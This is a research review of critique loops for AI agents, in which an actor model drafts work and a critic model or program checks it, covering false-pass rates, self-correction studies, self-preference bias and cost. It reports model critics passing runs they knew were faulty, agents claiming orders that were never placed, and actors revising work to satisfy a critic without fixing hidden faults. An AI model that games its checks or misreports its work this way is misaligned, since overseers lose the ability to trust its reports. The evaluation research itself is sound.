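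Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted 416 faults in runs where an agent reads hospital records and places orders, then used six openly available models as critics. The critics flagged 56% of correct runs when they saw only the final answer, and 7% when they saw the agent's actions and the record system's responses. For faults that left the answer unchanged, seeing the actions and responses raised $\Delta$ from about zero to 0.81. Adding the agent's reasoning didn't improve results overall and made misreported values harder to detect, which supports the decision in Outcomes to hide the actor's reasoning from the grader.

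Ghafouri compared the critics with two programs: the benchmark's own grader, which has reference answers and rules for the orders, and a stricter rule checker, which inspects the steps. The table gives the percentage of faults each detected.

| Planted fault | Benchmark's grader | Rule checker | Model critics, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 100 | 100 | 98 |
| Dose wrong by a factor of ten | 100 | 100 | 93 |
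| Wrong unit | 100 | 30 | 99 |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 100 | 0 | 95 |
| Laboratory result ignored | 100 | 100 | 78 |
| Order reported but never placed | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| Required laboratory check skipped | 0 | 100 | 95 |
| Value misreported | 100 | 70 | 49 |
| All faults | 91 | 71 | 84 |

The grader detected every fault except the 38 skipped laboratory checks, all of which it accepted. It relies on reference answers, which a loop in ordinary use wouldn't have. The rule checker and a majority vote of the critics don't need those answers, and together they detected 97% of the faults. That figure comes from favourable conditions, because Ghafouri selected the correct runs partly by whether they passed the rule checker, so the checker could not raise a false alarm on them.

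Misreported values were the hardest faults for the models to flag. Ghafouri reviewed 40 "safe" verdicts. In nine of them, the critic wrote in its explanation that the reported value contradicted the record but passed the run anyway, as Anthropic's early critic did.

It's difficult to say how common process faults are when nobody has deliberately inserted them. Among 587 unaltered runs that passed the grader, Ghafouri's rule checker found only nine with a missing laboratory lookup. Cao and colleagues, whose work Advani cites, found procedural violations in 27% to 78% of the reported successes on τ-bench. The two studies used different tasks and defined violations differently.

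### What a pass means

Suppose a share $p$ of the actor's drafts is good, meaning that they serve their purpose. The critic passes a good draft with probability $s$ and a bad one with probability $f$, the rate of false passes. The share of accepted drafts that is good is then

$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{ps}{ps + (1-p)f}$$

Suppose 60% of drafts are good ($p = 0.6$), and the critic passes 90% of good drafts ($s = 0.9$) and 20% of bad ones ($f = 0.2$). Out of 1,000 drafts, it passes 540 of the 600 good ones and 80 of the 400 bad ones. Of the 620 drafts that pass, 87% are good.

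This percentage depends on the actor as much as on the critic. The next table keeps $s$ at 0.9 and varies the other two numbers.

| Share of drafts that is good | Good share of passes, $f = 0.2$ | Good share of passes, $f = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98% | 99% |
| 60% | 87% | 96% |
| 20% | 53% | 82% |

When $f$ is 0.2, a pass is nearly conclusive on tasks that are easy for the actor, but if the actor succeeds only one time in five, an output that passes is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. A developer who measures a critic on easy tasks and then relies on it for hard ones will therefore trust it too much.

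As an actor improves, the critic's passes become more reliable, but a larger share of its rejections are wrong. Ghafouri calculated that if 5% of runs contained a fault, 63% of the strongest critic's warnings would be correct, compared with 25% if 1% of runs did.

Faults the critic can't see limit how far a pass can be trusted. Suppose 60% of drafts are good, and 30% of the bad ones have only such faults, like the missing eligibility check when the critic reads only the reply. These bad drafts pass as often as good ones, so even if the critic rejected every other bad draft, only $0.6/(0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.3)$, or 83%, of passed drafts would be good. Giving the critic access to the agent's steps could raise that figure, but improving its judgement could not.

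False fails add up as a rubric grows, so $s$ falls. With an independent 5% error rate on each of twelve criteria, a faultless draft passes only 54% of the time. This strictness doesn't make a pass more trustworthy. Suppose a bad draft breaks one of the criteria and the critic overlooks that fault 20% of the time. Good and bad drafts must both still pass the other eleven criteria, so false fails on those eleven remove the same proportion of each. With $p = 0.6$, the good share of passes is 88% whether the rubric has twelve criteria or only the one that the bad draft breaks. The additional criteria lead to extra rounds, which are worthwhile only if those criteria catch faults the others miss.

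### Trying again

The simplest response to a rejected draft is to discard it and have the actor start again. With the first set of numbers, a single attempt produces an accepted draft 62% of the time. Allowing up to three independent attempts raises this to $1 - 0.38^3$, or about 95%. An accepted draft is still good 87% of the time. The user therefore receives good work 82% of the time instead of 54%, but also receives bad work 12% of the time instead of 8%.

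Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves the general formula. If $A = ps + (1-p)f$ is the chance that one attempt passes, the chance of ending up with a good accepted draft within $N$ attempts is

$$P_N = \frac{ps}{A}\left(1 - (1-A)^N\right)$$

More attempts push the part in brackets towards 1. They do nothing to the fraction in front, which is the good share of passes.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) had already shown this limit in experiments. Models wrote at least 200 programs for each problem in HumanEval, and a program was accepted if it passed the benchmark's original tests. A larger set of hidden tests then showed which of the accepted programs were right. One accepted program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed the original tests because they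 contained only whole numbers.

Accepted programs from weaker models were more often wrong. For many of these models, the share of accepted programs that worked was lower than GPT-4o's success rate on a single attempt, so no number of retries could have let them match GPT-4o.

Stroebl and colleagues also penalized false passes. A correct program earned one point, and a wrong program that was accepted lost up to eight. With a four-point penalty, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even though the attempts themselves lost no points. When the penalty was high enough, it was better to make no attempts at all.

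The rate of false passes also rose with the number of attempts, while the formula with a single $p$ predicts that it stays level. It rose because problems differ in difficulty. The actor solves the easy ones within a few tries, so later attempts go to hard problems, where more of the drafts are bad. Suppose half the problems have $p = 0.9$ and half have $p = 0.3$, so the average is still 0.6. With the same critic as before, 87% of drafts accepted on the first attempt are good, compared with only 70% of those accepted on the third.

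*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports that, in mathematics, when a model had needed more attempts to get an answer past an imperfect checker, human experts found that more of the accepted answers were wrong. Language models that re-examined the same answers underestimated the errors. A late pass therefore deserves more suspicion, so a harness that discards rejected drafts should show the user which attempt passed.

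Difficulty also affects the chance of success. In Iyengar's example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved competition mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten attempts at each would have included a correct answer for 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

Adding critics doesn't always make a pass more trustworthy. On another set of mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers got past at least six of eight model critics. Iyengar shows that a majority vote makes a pass *less* trustworthy when it raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right ones. This happened on those mathematics problems but not on a set of difficult science questions. Repeating a single critic has a similar weakness. When Mohammadi ran the step-checking critic three times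 and took a majority vote, the vote missed 42 of the invented promises. In 32 of those cases, none of the three runs had flagged anything.

### Why feedback changes the calculation

These results concern attempts that are independent of each other, and Stroebl and colleagues did not test revision. In a critique loop, the actor starts from the rejected draft and the critic's comments, so both $p$ and $f$ can change from one round to the next. It helps to write the formula as odds:

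$$\frac{P(\text{good} \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{bad} \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{s}{f}$$

Good feedback raises $p$. If revised drafts are good 80% of the time instead of 60%, and the critic judges them as accurately as before, the share of passed drafts that are good rises from 87% to 95%. Making more fresh attempts can't raise this share, and the increase is the main argument for a critic that explains its verdicts.

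But feedback can also raise $f$, because the critic comments only on the faults it detects. Suppose a brief lacks a required figure and misquotes a source, and the critic detects only the missing figure. The first draft fails. The actor adds the figure but leaves the misquotation, so the second draft passes with a fault the critic can't detect. An actor that adapts to the critic's habits would make this worse. In the earlier numerical example, $f$ would have to rise from 0.2 to about 0.53 to cancel the benefit of the higher $p$.

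The brief on electric-car charging shows both effects: the grader's comments improved the source for EVgo's loss but left the outdated figure in place.

False fails also do more damage when the actor revises its draft than when it resamples. With resampling, rejecting a good draft wastes one attempt, which Stroebl and colleagues treat as a minor problem because the model can produce another. In a critique loop, the actor edits the good draft and may spoil it, as the coding agent in *Reflexion* did when it worked without its tests.

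A developer can't measure these effects from the critic's verdicts alone, because the verdicts don't show which passes are false. Iyengar's method estimates the rates for independent attempts from a pilot, typically with 8 to 64 samples per task, each labeled correct or incorrect. For a loop with feedback, someone would have to label drafts from every round, since a critic that is accurate on first drafts may be much less accurate on drafts the actor has already revised to pass its checks.

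## Does the loop improve the output, and when is it worth its cost?

An accurate critic can still do little to improve the output. The actor may be unable to fix the fault, or might have avoided it if its prompt had listed the criteria. Several fresh attempts might also have produced a better result for the same money. Studies that report gains from critique loops often don't separate these possibilities, and researchers have disagreed since 2023 about how much of the improvement comes from the critique.

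### The early dispute about self-correction

In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), a single model wrote an answer, commented on it and rewrote it, for up to four rounds. The prompt for the comments included examples that picked out a specific phrase and proposed a change. Across seven tasks, scores averaged about 20 percentage points higher than when the same models answered once.

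The gains behind this average varied widely by task. When asked to write a sentence using 20 to 30 given words, ChatGPT included 44% of them at first and 67% after revision. GPT-4's score on a dialogue task rose from 25% to 75%, but these figures appear to be the two sides of a head-to-head comparison, which would mean that an evaluator preferred the revised reply about three times in four. On school mathematics, GPT-4 improved only from 92.9% to 93.1%. The models rarely found their mathematical mistakes, and for 94% of the answers ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good.

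Madaan and colleagues examined 35 failed revisions of code and mathematics and found that most failed because of bad comments rather than poor rewriting. The comment gave the wrong location for the error in 33% of them and proposed an unsuitable fix in 61%. In the other 6%, the model carried out good advice badly.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, argued that several early successes of self-correction had other explanations. Some experiments had used the correct answer to decide when to stop revising. GPT-3.5's score on a set of multiple-choice questions rose from 75.8% to 89.7% with that help, but fell to 41.8% after two rounds of self-correction without it. Stopping at the correct answer prevents a model from changing an answer that is already right, and on multiple-choice questions it would raise the score even if the model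 guessed at random.

A little arithmetic shows why this protection matters. Suppose a share $a$ of answers is right before a round, and the round fixes a share $r$ of the wrong ones and spoils a share $b$ of the right ones. The new accuracy is

$$a' = a + (1-a)\,r - a\,b$$

An answer key sets $b$ to zero, so accuracy can't fall. Without one, a strong model has many more right answers to spoil than mistakes to fix. GPT-4 first answered 191 of 200 mathematics problems correctly, so even if it had fixed all nine mistakes, changing ten right answers to wrong ones would have lowered its score. After two rounds, it had 178 right.

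Huang and colleagues also traced some of the gains to a weak first prompt. In the task with the given words, the first prompt did not clearly require the model to use all of them, whereas in the feedback step the model had to identify missing words. They reran the task with GPT-3.5 and then added the requirement to the first prompt. The table gives the percentage of words the model included.

| First prompt | First draft | After the loop |
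|---|---|---|
| Original, as first published | 44.0 | 67.0 |
| Original, repeated | 53.0 | 61.1 |
| Rewritten to demand every word | 81.8 | 75.1 |

One call with the better prompt beat seven calls with the original prompt, and adding the loop to the better prompt made the result worse.

The two sets of findings are compatible because the tasks differ. A survey by Kamoi and colleagues, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), found no earlier work in which feedback from a prompted model led to successful self-correction on general tasks. Correction worked when reliable feedback came from outside the model, when developers had trained the model for it on a large scale, or when the task was exceptionally suitable. Using every word on a list is probably a task of the last kind, since a model that misses an error in its own algebra can still notice a missing word. This is encouraging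 for loops with written criteria, but only when the critic can recognise that a criterion has been violated.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Four set-ups would separate the effects that the early studies mixed together. Each uses the same actor on the same tasks.

| Set-up | First prompt | Work done |
|---|---|---|
| A | Task only | One draft |
| B | Task and criteria | One draft |
| C | Task and criteria | Independent drafts, from which the critic chooses one |
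| D | Task and criteria | Drafts revised with the critic's comments |

If each letter also stands for the average quality of the result, the total improvement divides into three parts:

$$D - A = \underbrace{(B-A)}_{\text{seeing the criteria}} + \underbrace{(C-B)}_{\text{more attempts}} + \underbrace{(D-C)}_{\text{feedback and revision}}$$

In the repeated experiment with the word list, seeing the criterion raised the score by 28.8 points, and the loop then lowered it by 6.7. A developer who compared only A with D would credit the critic with an improvement that one extra sentence in the prompt could have produced.

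Anthropic noticed a similar effect with much newer models. An engineer gave the actor and the critic the same four criteria for web page design, and even the first pages, made before any feedback, were noticeably better than pages made without the criteria. This was one person's impression rather than a measurement, but it makes a first draft written without the criteria a poor baseline for judging the loop.

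Madaan and colleagues tested whether more attempts could explain their results. They compared one refined ChatGPT output with four independent ones, and people still preferred the refined output to all four. This is good evidence that the number of drafts wasn't the whole explanation. But the independent drafts were written without the feedback step, so ChatGPT wrote them without seeing any requirement that appeared only in the feedback prompt.

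For C and D to be comparable, they must cost the same, and researchers don't all count cost in the same way. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) estimates the computation for a method as

$$\text{compute} = \sum_u 2P\,(T_{\text{in},u} + T_{\text{out},u}) + \text{compute for any separate verifier}$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters in the actor's model, and $T_{\text{in},u}$ and $T_{\text{out},u}$ are the tokens that call $u$ reads and writes. Reading matters in a loop because the actor may receive all its earlier drafts and comments again in every round. A count of written tokens alone therefore makes revision look cheaper than it is. Web searches and test runs belong in the total too.

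Both set-ups also need the same information. If the loop can run tests, the independent drafts should go through those tests too, and neither set-up should have the answer key. Both should be free to stop early. A grader other than the loop's critic has to score the results, because the actor in D has revised its work to satisfy that critic, and the critic's score would favour D even if the work had become no more useful.

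### More attempts for the same money

*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compared seven ways of using extra computation on mathematics problems. The baseline was to ask the question several times and return the most common answer. Mirzaei generated sixteen independent solutions to each question and drew smaller groups from them to plot the baseline's accuracy against the number of tokens written. He then compared each method with the baseline at the same number of tokens. None of the methods had access to the correct answer.

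None of the seven reliably beat voting. In all 18 comparisons where a model inspected its own work, the results were worse than voting. Ten of the differences were statistically reliable on their own, but only two remained so after correcting for the 36 comparisons made. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the largest tested, Self-Refine and a version of Reflexion that always retried scored 3.6 to 10.1 points below voting.

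In its original form, Reflexion retries only if the model labels its own answer wrong. The smallest model labeled every answer right, so the loop never ran, and the method scored well because it cost no more than a single attempt. A developer who looked only at accuracy and cost might have mistaken this for an efficient critic.

These results come from small models doing mathematics, with critics that had no rubric or tools. Voting also works only when a program can count matching answers. Ten versions of a report will all differ, so voting cannot choose among them. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) points out that drawing more samples makes it more likely that a good one exists but does not ensure that the system selects it. For documents, set-up C therefore needs a critic as much as D does.

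Revision works better for code because the actor can receive external error messages. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) compares up to five successive repairs with five independent attempts on HumanEval. For the three stronger models, repair solved at least as many problems as independent attempts did. The weakest, an 8-billion-parameter model, did better with independent attempts because it made poor use of the error messages. Across the four models, repair used 11% to 54% fewer tokens than independent attempts.

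Some of that saving may come from stopping early rather than from feedback. A repair loop can finish after one successful attempt, whereas the comparison always drew five independent programs. The same doubt applies to *CoRefine* (2026), whose method uses the model's confidence to decide whether to refine an answer further. It averaged between 1.4 and 4.8 rounds, depending on the limit, and reportedly needed a quarter to half as much computation as majority voting. But the voting used its full number of samples even on easy problems. *Adaptive Replay Refinement* (2026) describes sampling methods that stop once enough answers agree, which would have been a harder baseline to beat.

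### Physics problems with a separate judge

Niarchos, Papageorgakis and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Critique Improve AI-Assisted Theoretical Physics?*, tested whether the manner of criticism matters. Their system, SCALAR, had an actor, a critic and a judge work on three textbook problems: evaluating a function that relates a quantum field at two points too far apart for light to travel between them in the available time, calculating the lifetime of a heavy particle that decays into two lighter ones, and working out the scaling properties of several operators in string theory.

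The critic followed one of five strategies. It could challenge every claim aggressively, flag each error strictly, ask leading questions, offer gentle suggestions, or criticise without instructions about style. The researchers also varied the actor's prompt in twelve ways, for example by telling it that it was an expert or a student. They ran each combination five times on each problem, giving 900 runs for each of three actor-critic pairs.

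The judge compared every draft with a reference solution and scored it out of 100, with 50 points for correctness. A run *converged* if at least one draft had a final answer equivalent to the reference answer, a total score of at least 80, and a correctness score of at least 40. The actor and the critic did not receive the judge's comments. The table shows how often each pair converged, with QwQ-32B as the judge for every pair.

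| Actor and critic | Field at two points | Particle lifetime | String theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 8B, with the 70B version as critic | 69% | 54% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B, with itself as critic | 65% | 91% | 42% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as critic | 88% | 87% | 31% |

These rates include runs in which the first draft passed, which happened often when the 70B actor worked on the particle's lifetime, so the gain in score is a better measure of the dialogue's effect. The 70B actor's average score rose from 67.3 to 80.7, and the 8B actor's rose by almost the same amount.

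More dialogue didn't help equally everywhere. Niarchos and colleagues grouped drafts by their current score $s$ and calculated the average change in the next round:

$$v(s) = \mathbb{E}[\,s_{t+1} - s_t \mid s_t \approx s\,]$$

Where $v(s)$ is zero, another round brings no improvement on average. On the string theory problem, both DeepSeek actors reached this point at a score of about 63, well below a pass. The larger model got past a similar obstacle on the particle problem, but its size didn't help on this one.

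The critic's strategy had a clear effect only on Haiku, and only on its average score. Haiku scored above average on the two easier problems when the critic asked leading questions, made gentle suggestions or had no prescribed style, and below average when the critic was strict or aggressive. Score differences this large between the five strategies would rarely arise by chance ($p = 0.0009$), but the differences in convergence easily could ($p = 0.27$). For the two DeepSeek actors, no difference between strategies was statistically reliable, although gentle feedback ranked first for both. Telling the actor that it was an expert made no reliable difference either. There is therefore little evidence that a harsher critic improves an actor's output.

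The size of the improvement is harder to interpret. The critic had the reference solution, with instructions not to reveal it, so it could guide the actor toward a known answer. A critic with only a rubric for good reports can't do that. The judge also ended a run as soon as a draft passed, which protected right answers from further revision, as did the answer keys that Huang and colleagues objected to. The study also didn't compare the loop with independent attempts at equal cost.

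The results also depended heavily on the judge. With QwQ-32B as the judge, 31% of Haiku's runs on the string theory problem converged, compared with about 1% with Sonnet as the judge. The other judges' scores also rose during the dialogue, so the direction of the change is more reliable than the percentages in the table.

### Gains by round

Wan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification*, tested a critic that works while a research agent is running and has no reference answers. They first studied 90 earlier runs and sorted 555 mistakes into thirteen types, such as relying on the wrong source or drawing a conclusion too early. The critic summarises what the agent did, looks for behaviour that matches one of these types, and writes up to three questions that could expose an error. A second agent searches the web for the answers, and a judge rates the research agent's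 work from 1 to 4. If the score is 1 or 2, the research agent gets instructions for another attempt.

The main test used Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web research, file reading and reasoning. Accuracy was about 52.2% with no feedback, 56.5% after two rounds, a peak of 60.1% after four and 58.9% after ten. The first four rounds added about two points each, or thirteen more correct answers in total, and the next six reduced that gain to eleven.

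The critic's errors help explain the decline. In a separate test on 90 web questions, it rejected 30 of 42 wrong answers but also 10 of 48 right ones, as calculated from its published accuracy figures. As the agent corrects its easier mistakes, fewer fixable answers remain, but the critic keeps rejecting some good ones, so $r$ in the earlier equation falls faster than $b$. Wan and colleagues found this pattern when they tracked how answers changed between rounds.

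Other benchmarks gave less regular results. On XBench-DeepSearch, accuracy rose from 41% to 47% by the second round, fell back to 41% in the third and ended at 44%. On the very difficult BrowseComp, it rose from 5% to 10% by the second round and ended at 9%. Because the results were so uneven, four rounds may not be the best limit for other tasks.

Wan and colleagues argue that their method balances accuracy and cost better than running the whole agent several times and choosing the best answer, but they did not measure this. The critic also does new web research and may suggest a correct answer if it finds one, so some of the improvement could come from the added evidence rather than from criticism of the reasoning.

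Gains also shrank with each round in Self-Refine, where successive rounds of the word-list task added about 11, 6 and 3 points, averaged over three models. Later drafts could also be better in one respect and worse in another, so for some tasks Madaan and colleagues scored each version on several qualities and chose the output by score. Anthropic's engineer likewise often preferred a middle version of a web page to the last one. But in a run for a fictional Dutch art museum, the actor replaced a conventional page in the tenth round with a 3D gallery that visitors could walk through. A low cap on rounds would have prevented that, so for creative work it may be better to save every version and choose among them than to rely on the last.

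### Anthropic's results for Outcomes

According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), agents using Outcomes had a success rate up to 10 points higher than agents in a standard prompting loop, and the gains were largest on the hardest problems. In internal tests of file creation, success rose by 8.4% for Word documents and by 10.1% for PowerPoint slides.

These are Anthropic's figures for its own product, and it didn't publish the models, the number or kind of tasks, the rubrics, the number of rounds, the cost, or who decided whether a task had succeeded. "Up to" describes the best case, and the average could be much lower. For the files, it's also unclear whether the increase is in percentage points or relative to the starting rate. If the success rate started at 50%, a rise of 8.4% could mean 58.4% or 54.2%.

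What the 10-point improvement shows depends mostly on the baseline. If the standard loop had the same rubric, model and budget, the improvement would be good evidence that a separate grader helps. If the standard loop's actor never saw the rubric, some of the improvement may have come from the criteria alone. The size of the figures is plausible compared with those of Wan and colleagues, but a developer can't use them to predict how much Outcomes would improve a particular skill.

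### Cost and stronger actors

Anthropic's game maker cost over twenty times as much as the single-agent version, but the company didn't test whether spending the same money on several single-agent attempts would have produced one good application. The later music workstation took about four hours and $124 in tokens to build, and the actor used most of those hours, not the critic.

Claude Opus 4.6, which built the workstation, could reliably do more of the work alone than Opus 4.5 could, and on that work the critic became "unnecessary overhead". The critic still helped with parts of the build at the limit of the model's ability. Anthropic concludes that a critic is worth its cost when the task is beyond what the current model does reliably alone.

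A simple calculation shows how quickly this can change. Suppose a faulty result costs the user $20 to put right, and the loop fixes half of the faulty drafts without spoiling any good ones. If $p$ is the share of first drafts that are good, the loop saves on average

$$(1-p) \times 0.5 \times \$20$$

per task. When 60% of first drafts are good, that is $4. When 98% are good, it is 20 cents. The critic has to check every draft in both cases, so if each check costs $1, and revisions cost nothing, the loop stops paying for itself once more than 90% of first drafts are good. Charging for revisions, or allowing for good drafts that the loop spoils, would lower that threshold.

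But better actors also make better use of criticism. In Madaan and colleagues' tests, Vicuna-13B, a weak model even in 2023, often repeated its first answer or invented a conversation instead of revising, even when the feedback was correct. Wan and colleagues found that the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B barely improved over ten rounds, while a version trained on data that included 4,646 examples of verification improved from 26.7% to 32.2%. A loop is therefore likely to help most when the actor fails fairly often but can understand and carry out a correction.

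Since that range changes with each new model, Anthropic recommends re-examining a harness at every model release. Its engineer first cut the system back drastically, but the results got worse and it was hard to tell which parts had mattered. Removing one part at a time worked better. For a critique loop, this means running the same tasks with and without the critic while keeping the criteria in the actor's prompt, because removing both would make it unclear which had helped.

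The price of the check matters as much as the strength of the actor. If a one-cent validation script could find the same faults as the $1 critic in the example above, it would pay for itself until 99.9% of first drafts were good.

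## Who or what should act as the critic?

The critic can be a script, the actor checking its own draft in the same conversation, the same model in a fresh context, a different model, or a person. These critics differ in cost, in what they can see, and in how many of the actor's errors they share. A critic that makes the same false assumption as the actor will usually miss the resulting error.

| Critic | What it can see | Errors it probably shares with the actor | Cost |
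|---|---|---|---|
| The actor, same conversation | The draft, the reasoning behind it and all earlier tool results | Nearly all | One more reply |
| Same model, fresh context | Whatever the harness passes on | Its tastes and its gaps in knowledge | A new call that reads the material again |
| Different model | Whatever the harness passes on | Fewer, but models often make similar mistakes | Depends on the model |
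| Program | Only what its code examines | None, unless the actor wrote the program | Effort to write it, then almost nothing |
| Person | Whatever they have time to open | Few, though a confident summary may mislead them too | Usually the highest, in money and waiting time |

Whichever model acts as the critic, the harness can also give it tools to open files, search the web or query a database, so the developer has to decide separately how much access the critic gets.

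### Why models go easy on their own work

When Anthropic had agents evaluate work they had just produced, the agents tended to praise it confidently, even when a person could see that it was mediocre. The problem was worst in design, where there is no test for whether a page looks polished or generic.

A model that checks its own draft can still see the reasoning behind it. If it argued that a source was reliable, it rereads that argument when it checks the citation. Ghafouri's clinical critics were worse at detecting misreported values when they could read the actor's reasoning. Asking the actor how sure it is doesn't help much either. In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) asked an agent running on Gemma 4 31B for its confidence at each step. It reported complete certainty at 86% of the steps but failed 31% of the tasks on the study's main benchmark.

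A model may also favour text like its own. It probably tends to rate its usual phrasing and structure highly, so a bland page written that way is likely to pass.

Finally, the model may lack the knowledge that would have prevented the error. Suppose an agent wrongly believes a function returns a sorted list. It writes code that depends on the sorting, checks the code against that belief and finds nothing wrong. It can discover the error only from new information, for example by running the code or reading the function's documentation.

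Running the critic in a fresh context hides the actor's reasoning from it, but a critic that uses the same model still has the same preferences and gaps in knowledge. This limitation applies to the Outcomes grader, which runs the actor's model in a separate context. It also fits the experience of an Anthropic engineer, whose separate critic still tended to judge text from a language model generously. The engineer nevertheless found it far easier to make that critic sceptical than to make an actor critical of its own work. This is one engineer's account, without measurements, and it supports using a separate critic mainly because it is easier to adjust.

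### Self-preference when there is a rubric

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested whether written criteria stop models from favouring their own text. Earlier studies had mostly asked a model to choose the better of two texts or to give one text an overall score. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that, in comparisons of two texts, a model's preference for its own output correlated with its ability to recognise that output. Xu and colleagues (2024) reported in *Pride and Prejudice* that the bias grows during self-refinement. This is a particular danger for critique loops, because a model's comments can push each revision towards the kind of text it favours and raise the score without improving the text.

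Pombal and colleagues had twelve models judge each other's outputs and their own, usually one criterion at a time. They then compared each judge's false passes on its own work with its false passes on work by unrelated models:

$$R = \frac{f_{\text{own}}}{f_{\text{unrelated}}}$$

Each $f$ is the share of failed criteria that the judge marked as met, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

On IFEval, whose criteria are simple rules such as "no commas", eleven of the twelve judges had ratios above 1, but the difference was statistically reliable for only two, and the larger of their ratios was 1.3. The effect was stronger on LiveCodeBench, where each criterion was a test and the judge had to predict whether a program would pass it. Eight judges had ratios reliably above 1, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 1.8 and GPT-5 at 20.

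GPT-5's ratio makes it look worse than it is. It was the most accurate judge on this benchmark, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so it probably seldom passed other models' faulty code, and the ratio between two small rates can be large. A strong model's mistakes may also be harder for any judge to spot. When Pombal and colleagues compared only outputs of similar difficulty, the ratio for another OpenAI model, GPT-oss-120B, fell from 6.0 to 1.1 in the hardest group. But GPT-5's ratio was still at least 7 in each of the three hardest groups, so difficulty doesn't fully explain it.

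The third benchmark, HealthBench, grades medical conversations against human-written criteria, many of which call for judgement. After an adjustment for general strictness, GPT-5 scored itself about 4 points out of 100 higher than a panel of five models did, and the small model Gemma 3 4B scored itself almost 11 points higher. Self-preference was stronger on criteria about communication than on those about accuracy, and it was also stronger on criteria that penalise an answer for containing something. However, the two Llama models graded their own answers more strictly than those of others. The panel is an imperfect standard because it also consists of models.

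*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had eight models rank unnamed answers to medical questions, including their own. Every model ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Revealing the names slightly reduced this effect, so it did not depend on the names. Removing the rubric did not weaken it either, and the paper concludes that rubric design is not an effective way to control it. That conclusion seems too broad. Pombal and colleagues found much less self-preference when judges checked criteria than when they compared two texts, and very little for rules as plain as "no commas".

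### Errors that a fresh context leaves in place

*Verification Mirage* (2026) is the study closest to a critique loop. Six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images, both their own and those of the other five. They judged in a fresh context and weren't told which model had written each answer. All six were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than the others', even after the analysis controlled for how permissive each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were.

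The study reports the difference as an odds ratio:

$$\text{OR} = \frac{f_{\text{own}}/(1-f_{\text{own}})}{f_{\text{other}}/(1-f_{\text{other}})}$$

Here each $f$ is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. The odds ratios ranged from 2.32 to 8.53. If a critic passes 20% of other models' bad drafts, a ratio of 2.32 means that it passes 37% of its own, and 8.53 means 68%. If 60% of drafts are good and the critic passes 90% of those, then 87% of the drafts it accepts from other models are good. For its own drafts, that share falls to 79% at the lower ratio and 66% at the higher one.

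A developer who tests a critic on other models' mistakes will therefore overestimate how well it catches its own. The experiment doesn't show whether the critic misses its own mistakes because it prefers its own style or because it lacks the knowledge to spot them. Missing knowledge seems more likely, since answers to questions about images are usually short and leave little room for style. In that case, telling the critic to be stricter would make it reject more drafts without helping it tell which ones are wrong.

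### A different model

A different model may have knowledge that the actor lacks, but not always. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) tested pairs of models in which one solved problems and the other checked the solutions. Checkers tended to accept wrong solutions from their own model family. Even across families, they accepted more wrong answers when the two models' solutions were similar. Strong reasoning models gained least from checking themselves and most from a checker of another family. A model from a different supplier is therefore a better choice than a smaller version of the actor, if it is good enough at the task.

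Strong actors make mistakes that are hard to detect. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models checked solutions to difficult mathematics problems step by step. Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at finding errors in its own solutions. Claude Sonnet 4 did not have that problem, but it was no better as a critic because it labelled nearly everything as correct. All three models caught errors most easily in the solutions of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest model. *Variation in Verification* (2025) tested fifteen models as actors and also found that weaker actors' errors were easier to catch, even when the critic had more room to reason. A weak critic chosen to save money may therefore work well on a weak actor's drafts but poorly on a strong actor's drafts, which matter more.

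Several different critics can vote on an output. In Pombal and colleagues' tests, a panel of five models from different families showed less self-preference than its members and was at least as accurate. The quality of the judges contributed more to this than their variety. Some self-preference remained, and the developer pays for five verdicts instead of one. Iyengar's tests on mathematics problems also showed that models from different families share many errors.

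### An exact checker

A program avoids these problems wherever someone can write the criterion as code. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, compared GPT-4 as its own critic with programs that were always right. They used four kinds of puzzle, with a hundred problems of each:

- In the Game of 24, the model has to combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24.
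- In graph colouring, it assigns colours to linked points so that no two linked points match.
- In Blocksworld, it plans the moves that rearrange some stacks of blocks.
- Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with the names of objects and actions disguised.

GPT-4 wrote its critiques in response to a separate query, and the loop could run for up to fifteen rounds. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. The last column covers runs in which GPT-4 received no feedback and tried again until the program accepted an answer or it had made fifteen attempts.

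| Puzzle | One attempt | GPT-4 as critic | Program as critic | Program, fresh attempts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 38 | 28 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 37 | 40 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 87 | 68 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 8 | 9 |

The program improved the results on every puzzle. Self-critique improved only the Blocksworld result, by about a third as much as the program did, and made the other three worse.

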